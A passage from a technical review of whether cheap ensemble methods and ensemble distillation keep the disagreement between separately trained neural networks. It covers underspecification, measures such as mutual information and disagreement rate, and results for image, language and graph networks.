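# Cheap ensembles and ensemble distillation: do they preserve disagreement between models?

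## What ensemble disagreement measures and what a cheap substitute must keep

An ensemble is a group of trained models, called *members*, that receive the same input and whose predictions are combined, usually by averaging. With neural networks, the averaged prediction is usually more accurate than a single network's, and the spread of the individual predictions gives some idea of how firmly the training data determine the answer. But each member takes as much computation to train and run as a single model, so researchers have devised substitutes that need less. In some, the members share most of their weights. Others take several predictors from one training run or start all of them from the same pretrained model. Another method, distillation, trains a single network to imitate a whole ensemble. Because a substitute can match an ensemble's accuracy and still lose the disagreement between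 its members, this section explains what that disagreement is for and what would count as keeping it.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Ordinary training and testing don't select among these predictors, so which one the pipeline returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

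Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine only that difference, so many pairs of β and D fit equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

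Deep networks behave in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the 50 networks scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. The ordinary scores were not a useful guide to which network would do best on corrupted images.

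A further test used ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. The 50 networks averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Yet two networks from the group gave different labels on 50.9% of the images on average, against 24.5% on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Some of that rise comes from the difficulty of the task, because networks that are wrong on about three-quarters of the images can often give different wrong labels. Still, two networks with the same accuracy can disagree on half the images, and comparing their accuracies would not reveal this. Thirty copies of a larger model, all fine-tuned from the same checkpoint pretrained on about 300 million images, disagreed less, but their disagreement also rose, from 9.4% on the matching ImageNet classes to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

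The study found similar effects in text. It pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied on a gender stereotype far more than others, though nobody had designed them to differ in this way.

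The problem persists in newer and larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model built on a large language model, using 460 hours of recorded speech and six seeds. Word error rates spanned 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from the same corpus and 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error rate on the original corpus had the highest on Common Voice. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed could affect the results mainly through the order of the data and dropout (the random dropping of units during training). With a decoder four times as large, the gap was smaller but remained, with error rates over three seeds spanning 0.06 points on the original corpus and 2.66 on Common Voice.

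D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another cause of failure in use, misleading patterns in the training data. For example, some skin-lesion classifiers learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so training favors using them whatever the network's seed, and comparing networks trained from different seeds would not reveal the problem. Disagreement between networks therefore shows that the data did not settle the answer, but networks that agree may still share a fault.

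### How a deep ensemble works

A deep ensemble turns the comparison of seeds into a tool that can run on every input. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe. Take M copies of one network design (they recommend five), each of which outputs a probability for every class. Give each copy its own random starting weights. Train every copy on the full training set, shuffled separately, with a loss such as log loss that rewards accurate probabilities. The copies never interact, so they can train in parallel. At use, average the probabilities that the copies give to each class *c*:

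$$\bar p(c)=\frac{p_1(c)+p_2(c)+\dots+p_M(c)}{M}$$

An older approach, bagging, makes members differ by giving each a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging hurt performance and that random starting weights and shuffling were enough. On ImageNet, their method cut the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that for language models, changing only the starting weights or only the data order gives most of the benefit of ensembling, with data order helping somewhat more. The usual explanation for why members differ is that separate runs end in different loss basins, which are separate low-loss regions of the space of weights.

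An ensemble can expose underspecification because each member is one of the many functions that fit the data. The members learn the same thing where the training data determine the answer, and extrapolate differently elsewhere. However, the calculation does not compare the input with the training set. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which applies ensembles to engineering simulation, notes that whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs must be checked empirically in each case. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues checked this by showing letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The ensemble's averaged probabilities became more spread out as the number of members, M, grew. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Separate evidence is needed to show whether even a full ensemble's disagreement is a good guide, but it is still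 the standard for judging cheap methods.

### Three ways to measure disagreement

The plainest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of N inputs on which two members i and j name different labels:

$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i(x_n)\neq \hat y_j(x_n)\right]$$

ŷ is the label that a member gives the highest probability, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. The rate is easy to interpret but ignores confidence, so two members that slightly favor different labels count the same as two that strongly favor different labels.

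The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)=\sum_{c}p_i(c)\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{p_j(c)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two members' predicted distributions is zero when the distributions match. It depends on which member comes first, and it grows without limit as member j's probability for a class that member i considers likely approaches zero. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that a single such class can dominate an average over pairs. The measure suits language models, which output a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used it to compare models that differed only in seed throughout training. The models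 converged early in training, then diverged. Larger models later slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions converged less reliably for rare tokens than for common ones.

For a whole ensemble the usual measure is mutual information. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even spread. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

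$$\mathrm{MI}(x)=H\!\left(\bar p\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The right-hand form shows that the mutual information is also the average KL divergence from each member to the mean, or Jensen–Shannon divergence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of those divergences, so their figure is M times the mutual information.

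Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member has an entropy of 0.325, and subtracting this leaves a mutual information of 0.368. Now suppose both members predict (0.5, 0.5). The average and its entropy are the same, but each member also has an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a calibration method that treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately, compares the first case to several doctors who contradict one another and the second to several doctors who are each too unsure to make a diagnosis.

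In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) interpret the formula as dividing total uncertainty into two parts. The members' average entropy estimates data uncertainty, which more training cannot remove, as when two classes overlap. Mutual information estimates knowledge uncertainty, more often called epistemic uncertainty, which further data could remove. This division is a convention and has weaknesses. Members with outputs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) predict different labels, but their mutual information is only 0.020 nats. It is higher, at 0.143 nats, for outputs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.99, 0.01), which predict the same label. Gillis and Trappenberg report the first weakness as a known objection, that mutual information understates the disagreement between members whose predictions are diffuse but distinct. A study is therefore more useful if it reports both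 the disagreement rate and the mutual information.

### What the cheap methods save

An ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation to train, M times the memory to store, and M forward passes for each prediction (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). Running the members in parallel on several machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A substitute for the ensemble may reduce one of these three requirements and leave the others unchanged.

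| Family of methods | Training compute | Memory | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate output heads or subnetworks in one network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Shared weights with small changes for each member | Lower if members divide the data in each step; otherwise near the full cost | Lower | One batched pass, though the work inside it grows with the number of members |
| Dropout samples from one network | Lower | Lower | Full cost, one pass per sample |
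| Snapshots saved during one training run | Lower | Full cost | Full cost |
| Complete copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model | Lower, since pretraining happens once | Full cost | Full cost unless the copies are pruned |
| Small adapters on one frozen pretrained model | Lower | Lower | Near the full cost |
| Distillation into a single network | Higher, since the ensemble has to exist first | Lower after training | Lower |

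Extra training terms that push members apart reduce none of these costs. They are an addition to the methods in the table.

The savings vary within some entries. For output heads, *probly* (2026) describes a version in which ten members share everything except a final linear layer. This is about as much as members can share, and splitting the network lower down saves less. For shared weights, the best-known method is BatchEnsemble, which keeps one weight matrix per layer and rescales it for each member with two short vectors. Gillis and Trappenberg list it as needing the same resources to train as a single network. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that a four-member BatchEnsemble saved memory but little training time. It had 11.22 million parameters, compared with 44.71 million for four separate networks. It took 61 minutes to train, compared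 with 75 for the four networks and 15 for a single one. The training figures differ because BatchEnsemble's original scheme gives each of the four members a quarter of every batch, whereas Zamyatin and colleagues let every member see every example.

Substitutes for a deep ensemble can be much faster at inference. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) combines three pruned versions of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. This combination processed a test set in 24.55 seconds, compared with 23.07 seconds for a single model and 69.06 for a three-member deep ensemble.

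### Four things to keep

At least four properties of ensemble disagreement matter, and a substitute can keep one without the others. For each property, the fair comparison is with a full ensemble of the same size, trained on the same data and evaluated on the same inputs.

The *level* of disagreement is its size, for example the average mutual information over a test set. It matters when a system uses the number directly, such as by refusing to answer when disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold. Zamyatin and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and measured disagreement as Jensen–Shannon divergence. On ordinary test images, a four-member deep ensemble averaged 0.037 and its substitute, BatchEnsemble, averaged 0.002. BatchEnsemble would almost never exceed a threshold chosen for the deep ensemble.

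*Growth under shift* is the rise in disagreement as inputs move further from the training data, which Malinin and colleagues describe as the ideal behavior for an ensemble. The deep ensemble's divergence rose from 0.037 to 0.176 on badly corrupted images and to 0.277 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the trained classes. BatchEnsemble's rose from 0.002 to 0.008 and 0.010. On house numbers, that is a rise of 0.240 for the deep ensemble and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. The ratios are roughly comparable, at about fivefold and sevenfold for the deep ensemble and fourfold and fivefold for BatchEnsemble. But they make BatchEnsemble look better than it should, because its figures have only one significant digit or so and the 0.010 has a margin of error of 0.006. Studies of growth should therefore report the starting level as well as the rise.

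*Ranking* is the order of individual inputs by disagreement. It matters when a person can review only the hundred most doubtful cases, or when a system picks the examples most worth labelling. If a substitute shrank every value by a factor of twenty, its level would be wrong but its ranking would be perfect, and a new threshold would correct the error. Two methods can also have the same average disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar data but assign the highest disagreement to different images within each set. Averages over a test set cannot reveal this difference, but a rank correlation with the full ensemble's scores on individual inputs would.

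The remaining property is the *identity* of members across inputs. In a deep ensemble, member 3 is the same function on every input, so it provides a complete and consistent alternative account of the data. Underspecification is about such alternative accounts. For example, whether a BERT model relies on a gender stereotype shows only across many sentences, so the same model must be tested on all of them.

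*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to make this precise through joint predictions, which assign probabilities to several labels at once. Its example is a drawing that a network labels as a rabbit or a duck with probability 0.5 each. If people really do split evenly over the drawing, knowing one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's. If everyone sees the same animal and the network merely lacks the data to know which, the first label determines the second. The prediction for one label is the same in both cases, but the prediction for a pair of labels differs.

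The two members from the earlier example show the same effect across two images. Let member A predict (0.9, 0.1) on both images and member B predict (0.1, 0.9) on both. The probability that both images belong to the first class is then the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.41. If A and B trade predictions on the second image, it is 0.09. If predictions cannot be matched to members across images, one can only multiply the averages, which gives 0.25. Each image has the same averaged prediction and the same mutual information of 0.368 in all three cases, so no measure computed on one input at a time can distinguish them. A single network that outputs a spread of predictions for each input separately could match a full ensemble on level, growth and ranking and still have no members whose predictions can be followed from one input to another.

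Member identity also affects how much information several labels provide together. *BatchBALD* (2019), a method for choosing a batch of examples to label, computes the mutual information between a model's parameters and all the labels in the batch jointly, because adding up the scores of single inputs overstates the total. In the example with A and B, the sum is 0.736 nats but the joint figure is only 0.514, because the first label already favours one member and the second therefore adds less information.

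### Why accuracy and calibration do not settle the matter

An ensemble's accuracy depends only on its averaged prediction and the true label. The same is true of its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, as researchers normally compute it. A pair of models that predicts (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) therefore gets the same accuracy and calibration scores as a pair that predicts (0.5, 0.5) twice. A single network that perfectly reproduced an ensemble's average would match its accuracy and calibration on any data, including shifted data, but its disagreement would be zero.

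Under log loss, the average of the members' predicted probabilities never scores worse than the members do on average, and it scores better only where they give the true label different probabilities. A gain over the average score of a method's own members therefore indirectly proves that they disagree on some of the test data. Papers often compare with a separately trained single network instead, and then the gain may come from better members. Even a gain over the method's own members, if measured on familiar data, is little evidence of disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

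Even for a single network, calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to behaviour on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues compared two classifiers of retinal photographs that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The classifiers' calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth. The usual correction is to rescale a network's confidence after training, using held-out data, but Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this does not help the network tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

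Joint predictions can also improve while error rate and ordinary log loss barely change. Osband and colleagues found this when they attached a small extra network to an ImageNet classifier to produce varied predictions. Its joint predictions beat those of a 100-member ensemble, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members. They also prove that a model with a small log loss on single inputs can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing in some problems, and that a small loss on joint predictions rules this out.

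Scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, those from a source unlike the training data, often depend on the averaged prediction too, so they test disagreement less directly than they seem to. Zamyatin and colleagues used each method's highest averaged probability as its confidence and measured how often a CIFAR-10 image received more confidence than a house number. This happened 92.4% of the time with the deep ensemble, 88.4% with dropout sampling and 89.3% with a single network. Dropout sampling therefore scored slightly below a network with no members to disagree, even though its divergence on the house numbers was a respectable 0.122.

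## How informative the disagreement of independently trained networks is

Losing a full ensemble's disagreement matters only if that disagreement is informative, and the evidence on this is mixed. Disagreement between separately trained networks closely tracks their error rate, often even on shifted data. But each network's own confidence may already provide much of the same information, and some kinds of network hardly disagree at all.

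### Disagreement as an estimate of error

If two networks are each wrong on a share *e* of inputs, their disagreement rate can range from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2*e*, when their mistakes never coincide. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the rate is close to *e*. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. When only the order of the data differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported a similar match in 2020, but for networks trained on separate datasets, where one would expect more disagreement. Since counting disagreements requires no labels, two training runs can estimate the error rate on new, unlabeled data.

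Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. In the two-class case, suppose a share *q* of possible training runs predicts class 0 on each of a group of inputs. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If the vote is calibrated, a share *q* of these inputs belongs to class 0. A random run is wrong with probability 1 − *q* on those inputs and with probability *q* on the rest, so its error rate is also 2*q*(1 − *q*). Since this holds for every *q*, it holds for the whole dataset. It does not hold for each input separately. On many images the disagreement was well above or below the error, and the differences canceled out. Disagreement may therefore estimate the overall error rate well but not reliably identify which answers are wrong.

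Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reply that the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's votes predict, so if the ensemble is calibrated, disagreement must match the actual error. The same holds for two labels drawn at random from a single calibrated network's probabilities. They also call the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that disagreement was supposed to replace. In their experiment with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as disagreement rose. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Yet error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the theory doesn't explain.

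They also object that the disagreement rate includes disagreements on ambiguous pictures where both networks are nearly undecided, so it measures total uncertainty, not only the epistemic part.

On shifted data, disagreement often matches error, but not always. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of pretrained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested each pair on all four. Disagreement roughly matched error except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

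In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) looked for a weaker regularity across hundreds of networks. On many shifts, a network's accuracy on new data is a linear function of its accuracy on familiar data, after a standard rescaling. They found that agreement between pairs of networks then follows nearly the same line. For a re-collected version of ImageNet, the slopes were 0.946 for accuracy and 0.972 for agreement. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on new data. Where the pattern held, this predicted the error on new data to within about two percentage points on average. The pattern failed on tissue images from a different hospital, a clear case of underspecification, where accuracy on familiar images explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy on the new ones. Agreement did not follow a line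 there either, so the failure can be detected in advance.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) finds that, for lightly fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, random starting values for the output layer are the only source of randomness that reliably produces the agreement-on-the-line pattern.

### Ensembles under distribution shift

Much of the deep ensemble's reputation comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, dropout sampling and several other methods on images, text and advertising data. The benchmark applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five strengths. Ensembles were the most accurate under shift. The methods were about equally well calibrated under mild distortion, but ensembles were the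 best calibrated under strong distortion. In a test on newsgroup posts, only ensembles gave consistently more spread-out predictions for posts on topics absent from training. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain of ensembles of 50.

Deep ensembles didn't always perform best. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a probability distribution over the weights did better than the ensemble under strong shift, and on heavily scrambled advertising data, dropout did better on one measure. Every method became less reliable as the shift grew. Later work has kept deep ensembles as the standard comparison, but this benchmark doesn't show that their advantage comes from disagreement. It measured accuracy, calibration and the entropy of the averaged prediction, and a single network could in principle match an ensemble on all three.

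Ovadia and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that an ensemble does better because it has more parameters. They doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion.

### Does disagreement add to the members' own uncertainty?

Three years later, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, came to a less favorable conclusion. They began by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. As a measure of the uncertainty of a prediction *p* they used U(*p*) = 1 − Σ *p*(*c*)², which is zero when all the probability is on one class. For an ensemble,

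$$U(\bar p)=\sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m\!\left[p_m(c)\right]+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)$$

The first term is the variance between members, which measures disagreement. The second is the members' own average uncertainty. For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total is 0.5, of which 0.32 comes from disagreement and 0.18 from the members' own uncertainty.

One study trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five networks in each, and tested them on re-collected, substituted and corrupted images. As in earlier studies, variance between members was higher on the shifted data. The study then compared shifted and familiar images for which the members' own average uncertainty was the same. At each level of uncertainty, the average variance on the two kinds of image differed by no more than a few percentage points, or the difference was not statistically significant.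 Disagreement therefore rose on shifted data because more of the images left each network unsure by itself, not because disagreement responded to unfamiliarity in its own right.

The averages reported by Zamyatin and colleagues are consistent with this. Their full ensemble's disagreement was nearly five times as high on badly corrupted images as on ordinary ones. The members' own average entropy, calculated by subtracting disagreement from the entropy of the averaged prediction, rose about fourfold, from 0.099 to 0.417. On images of house numbers, disagreement rose 7.5-fold and the members' average entropy rose 5.6-fold. Abe and colleagues' shifted images all belonged to classes the networks had learned, so their result may not extend fully to inputs outside those classes.

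Abe and colleagues show that this pattern is not mathematically necessary, since exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible model by its fit to the data, does give higher variance on unfamiliar inputs even when the other kind of uncertainty is equal. They conclude against treating ensemble members as samples from the true Bayesian distribution and advise caution in reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

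They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single, wider one. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a re-collected test set. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.77 on the re-collected set, roughly what one would expect from two equally good ensembles. The variance of the members' predictions equals the ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member, so disagreement mostly indicates where a larger network would also do better. Ensembles also had no special robustness, since their errors on shifted data were what one would predict for a single network with the same error on familiar data.

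Ovadia and colleagues' larger networks did not help, which seems to contradict this result, but they doubled the filters and took whatever performance resulted, whereas Abe and colleagues picked a network that already matched the ensemble. Abe and colleagues concede that training such a network is not always straightforward. Choosing a single network is also risky. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that networks trained independently on the same data vary widely in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, and that combining them helps substantially. It compares the ensemble with the individual networks, not with a larger network of equal performance, so its finding and Abe and colleagues' can both be true.

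### What this means for underspecification

Abe and colleagues' result weakens the case for using disagreement as a warning sign. If disagreement rises only when each member also becomes less confident, one good network's confidence might give nearly the same warnings. But underspecification also leaves open which of the many functions that fit the data is right, and a larger network does not help with that because training still picks only one. Had D'Amour and colleagues trained one larger BERT model instead of many, they would have found one degree of reliance on the gender stereotype and no sign that others were possible.

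Disagreement between members lets an ensemble update its predictions from a new label without retraining. Suppose member A predicts (0.9, 0.1) for every image in an unfamiliar group and member B predicts (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which a single network might also predict. If a person then labels one of the images as the first class, Bayes' rule raises the weight of A from 0.5 to 0.9, and the ensemble's probability that the next image belongs to that class rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The single network still predicts 0.5 unless someone retrains it. Abe and colleagues measured uncertainty one image at a time, so they could not have detected this advantage.

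The advantage depends on having a roughly correct function among the members, and a few random seeds give no assurance of that. They show how far apart training happens to land, which is at most how far apart equally good functions can be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for the worst case instead. Given a classifier *h*, they search for a second classifier *h′* that agrees with it on familiar data, *S*, and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data, *T*. *ODD* (2025), which builds on this method, writes the quantity to maximize as

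$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h')$$

where ε is the disagreement rate on each dataset. The error on familiar data, plus the largest Δ and an allowance for sampling, gives an upper bound on the error on new data. The bound assumes that the true labels do not differ from *h* in this way by more than the classifier that the search found. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a search which finds too little disagreement makes the bound look tighter, while the real error may exceed it. An ensemble that differs only in its seeds does not search at all, so its agreement is weaker evidence still.

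### How averaging hides disagreement

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows that when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble, disagreement between the members disappears as they get larger. Each member's prediction is an average over random training runs. With more runs, it approaches the average over every run that the training procedure could produce. That average is the same for all members, so their predictions converge.

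The individual networks still disagree. Mutual information over all of them equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within groups. For example, if two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and two predict (0.1, 0.9), their mutual information is 0.368 nats. If they are grouped into pairs with one network of each kind, both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5). All 0.368 nats are then within the pairs and can't be detected by comparing the pairs' average predictions.

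Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on images of house numbers shrank toward zero and became a slightly less reliable way to tell those images from CIFAR-10 images. Disagreement collapsed in the same way in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees.

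Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a large network, whose wide layers average over many internal units. In one experiment, ensembles of ten simple networks were trained on handwritten digits and then tested on pictures of clothing. The last column of the table gives the probability that disagreement is higher on a random clothing picture than on a random digit.

| Width of each network | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Clothing ranked above digits |
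|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| 8 times | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% |
| 128 times | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

Disagreement fell by three-quarters on digits and by half on clothing, but it separated the two slightly better. A new threshold would therefore compensate for the lower disagreement. The improvement may not be general. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found much worse detection for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. Fehlauer and colleagues' larger language models also converged across seeds, which is consistent with the fall in disagreement.

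To test the hypothesis of hidden averaging, Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network by learning which rows and columns of its weight matrices to keep. Their mutual information on clothing was 0.086, not far below the 0.114 of ten separately trained networks of that width. But the procedure rewarded the subnetworks for using different weights, so it may have created some of the measured diversity. Kirsch accepts that the result is consistent with hidden averaging but doesn't prove it.

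### Graph networks that barely disagree

Even at ordinary size, independently trained graph neural networks disagree little with one another. These networks make predictions about connected items, such as points on a road network or atoms in a molecule. In the common message-passing design, each layer updates an item, or node, by combining its features with those of its neighbors. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained five-member ensembles of such networks on eight datasets.

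Their first case is predicting traffic speeds. By negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, a single network scored 2.51, the ensemble 2.39, and a baseline that gave every location the same average speed and spread 1.37. The ensemble was confident almost everywhere, including far from the locations with training data. This failure was extreme, and on the other datasets ensembles generally beat the baseline but gained little over a single network. In classification, the ensemble assigned under 1% more probability to the correct answers, compared with roughly 20% in well-known vision studies. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and came mostly from more accurate average predictions. Increasing the ensemble from five networks to ten did not improve the results.

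The members also disagreed little in absolute terms. In the classification tasks, mutual information divided by the logarithm of the number of classes rarely exceeded 0.1. Low values alone don't distinguish these members from Zamyatin and colleagues' image ensemble, which scored under 0.02 on the same scale for ordinary test images. The image ensemble differed in that its disagreement rose to about 0.1 on house numbers.

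The shift experiment is therefore more important. Vieira and colleagues trained on nodes whose neighbors had few links to one another and tested on nodes in tightly connected neighborhoods. In a regression task, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but its gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3%. In a classification task, average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.47 and the gain stayed below 1%. These gains measure disagreement only indirectly, but in classification, the ensemble would have gained more over its members' average if the members had given clearly different probabilities to the correct class.

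Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which suggests that the members had reached separate parts of weight space but computed nearly the same function. Different weights therefore don't guarantee different functions, even in a full ensemble.

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for predictions about nodes. Message passing makes predictions smooth, meaning that neighboring nodes get similar values. They measure roughness by the energy E(*z*), the sum of (*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*)² over all connected pairs of nodes. Consider how far one member deviates from the ensemble's average. At the training nodes the deviation is close to zero, because every member fits the labels, and from one node to the next it can change only a little. On a simple chain, the squared deviation *k* steps from a training node is at most *k* times the deviation's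 energy. For members that fit the training labels exactly, the general bound on the total variance between members is

$$V\le\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here ρ is an upper limit on the average energy of the members' predictions, and E_min is the lowest energy of any function that fits the labels. The difference is the extra roughness that allows members to disagree. λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes, which allows more disagreement there. In line with this, the largest gain, about 14%, came on a dataset where neighboring nodes tend to have different values.

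The bound limits disagreement, but disagreement could have been higher than it was. On the traffic data, a Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32, much better than the ensemble and slightly better than the baseline. This kind of network could therefore give more useful uncertainty estimates than retraining with new seeds produced. The members agreed at least partly because of how the networks were designed, and their agreement was no sign that the data determined the answer.

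### When low disagreement is a loss

Low disagreement in a cheap ensemble is a flaw only where a full ensemble would have disagreed more. BatchEnsemble clearly lost disagreement on the house numbers, where the full ensemble disagreed strongly. Full ensembles of message-passing networks disagree very little, so a cheap ensemble with almost no disagreement would lose little there, and matching the full ensemble would not show whether the method preserves disagreement in general. Disagreement also depends on the size of the members. In Kirsch's digit experiment, widening the networks cut the full ensemble's disagreement to a quarter, so a substitute built from wide networks could disagree less than a full ensemble of narrow ones even if sharing or compression had removed none of it.

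Disagreement cannot reveal mistakes that all members share, whether it comes from the full ensemble or from a substitute that reproduces it perfectly. Such mistakes were not rare in Jiang and colleagues' results. With 33.7% error and 30.7% disagreement, two networks must have given the same wrong label on at least 3% of the images, and possibly on as many as 18%.

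## Separate output heads and subnetworks in one network

Getting several predictors from one network takes the least computation when they share every layer except the last. The shared layers, called the *trunk*, turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. Each member of the ensemble has its own output layer, or *head*, which turns the features into class probabilities. But heads that differ only in their starting weights learn almost exactly the same thing. Other designs share less of the network, either by splitting the trunk earlier or by dividing its units among the members.

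Each member in these designs is a fixed function of the input, so the same member can be identified across inputs. However, the amount of disagreement between members and its growth under distribution shift may differ from those in an ensemble of separately trained networks.

### Why heads on one trunk converge

The simplest case is a trunk that has finished training and no longer changes. Let $h_n$ be the features of training example $n$, and let $w_c$ be the weights with which a head scores class $c$. With log loss and the usual penalty on large weights, every head minimizes the same function:

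$$L(W)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\ln\sum_{c}e^{\,w_c\cdot h_n}-w_{y_n}\cdot h_n\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, meaning it never curves downward, and the term subtracted from it is linear. The penalty curves upward in every direction, so the whole loss is strictly convex. It cannot have two minima, because the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than either. All heads therefore have the same best weights, and gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches them from any starting point.

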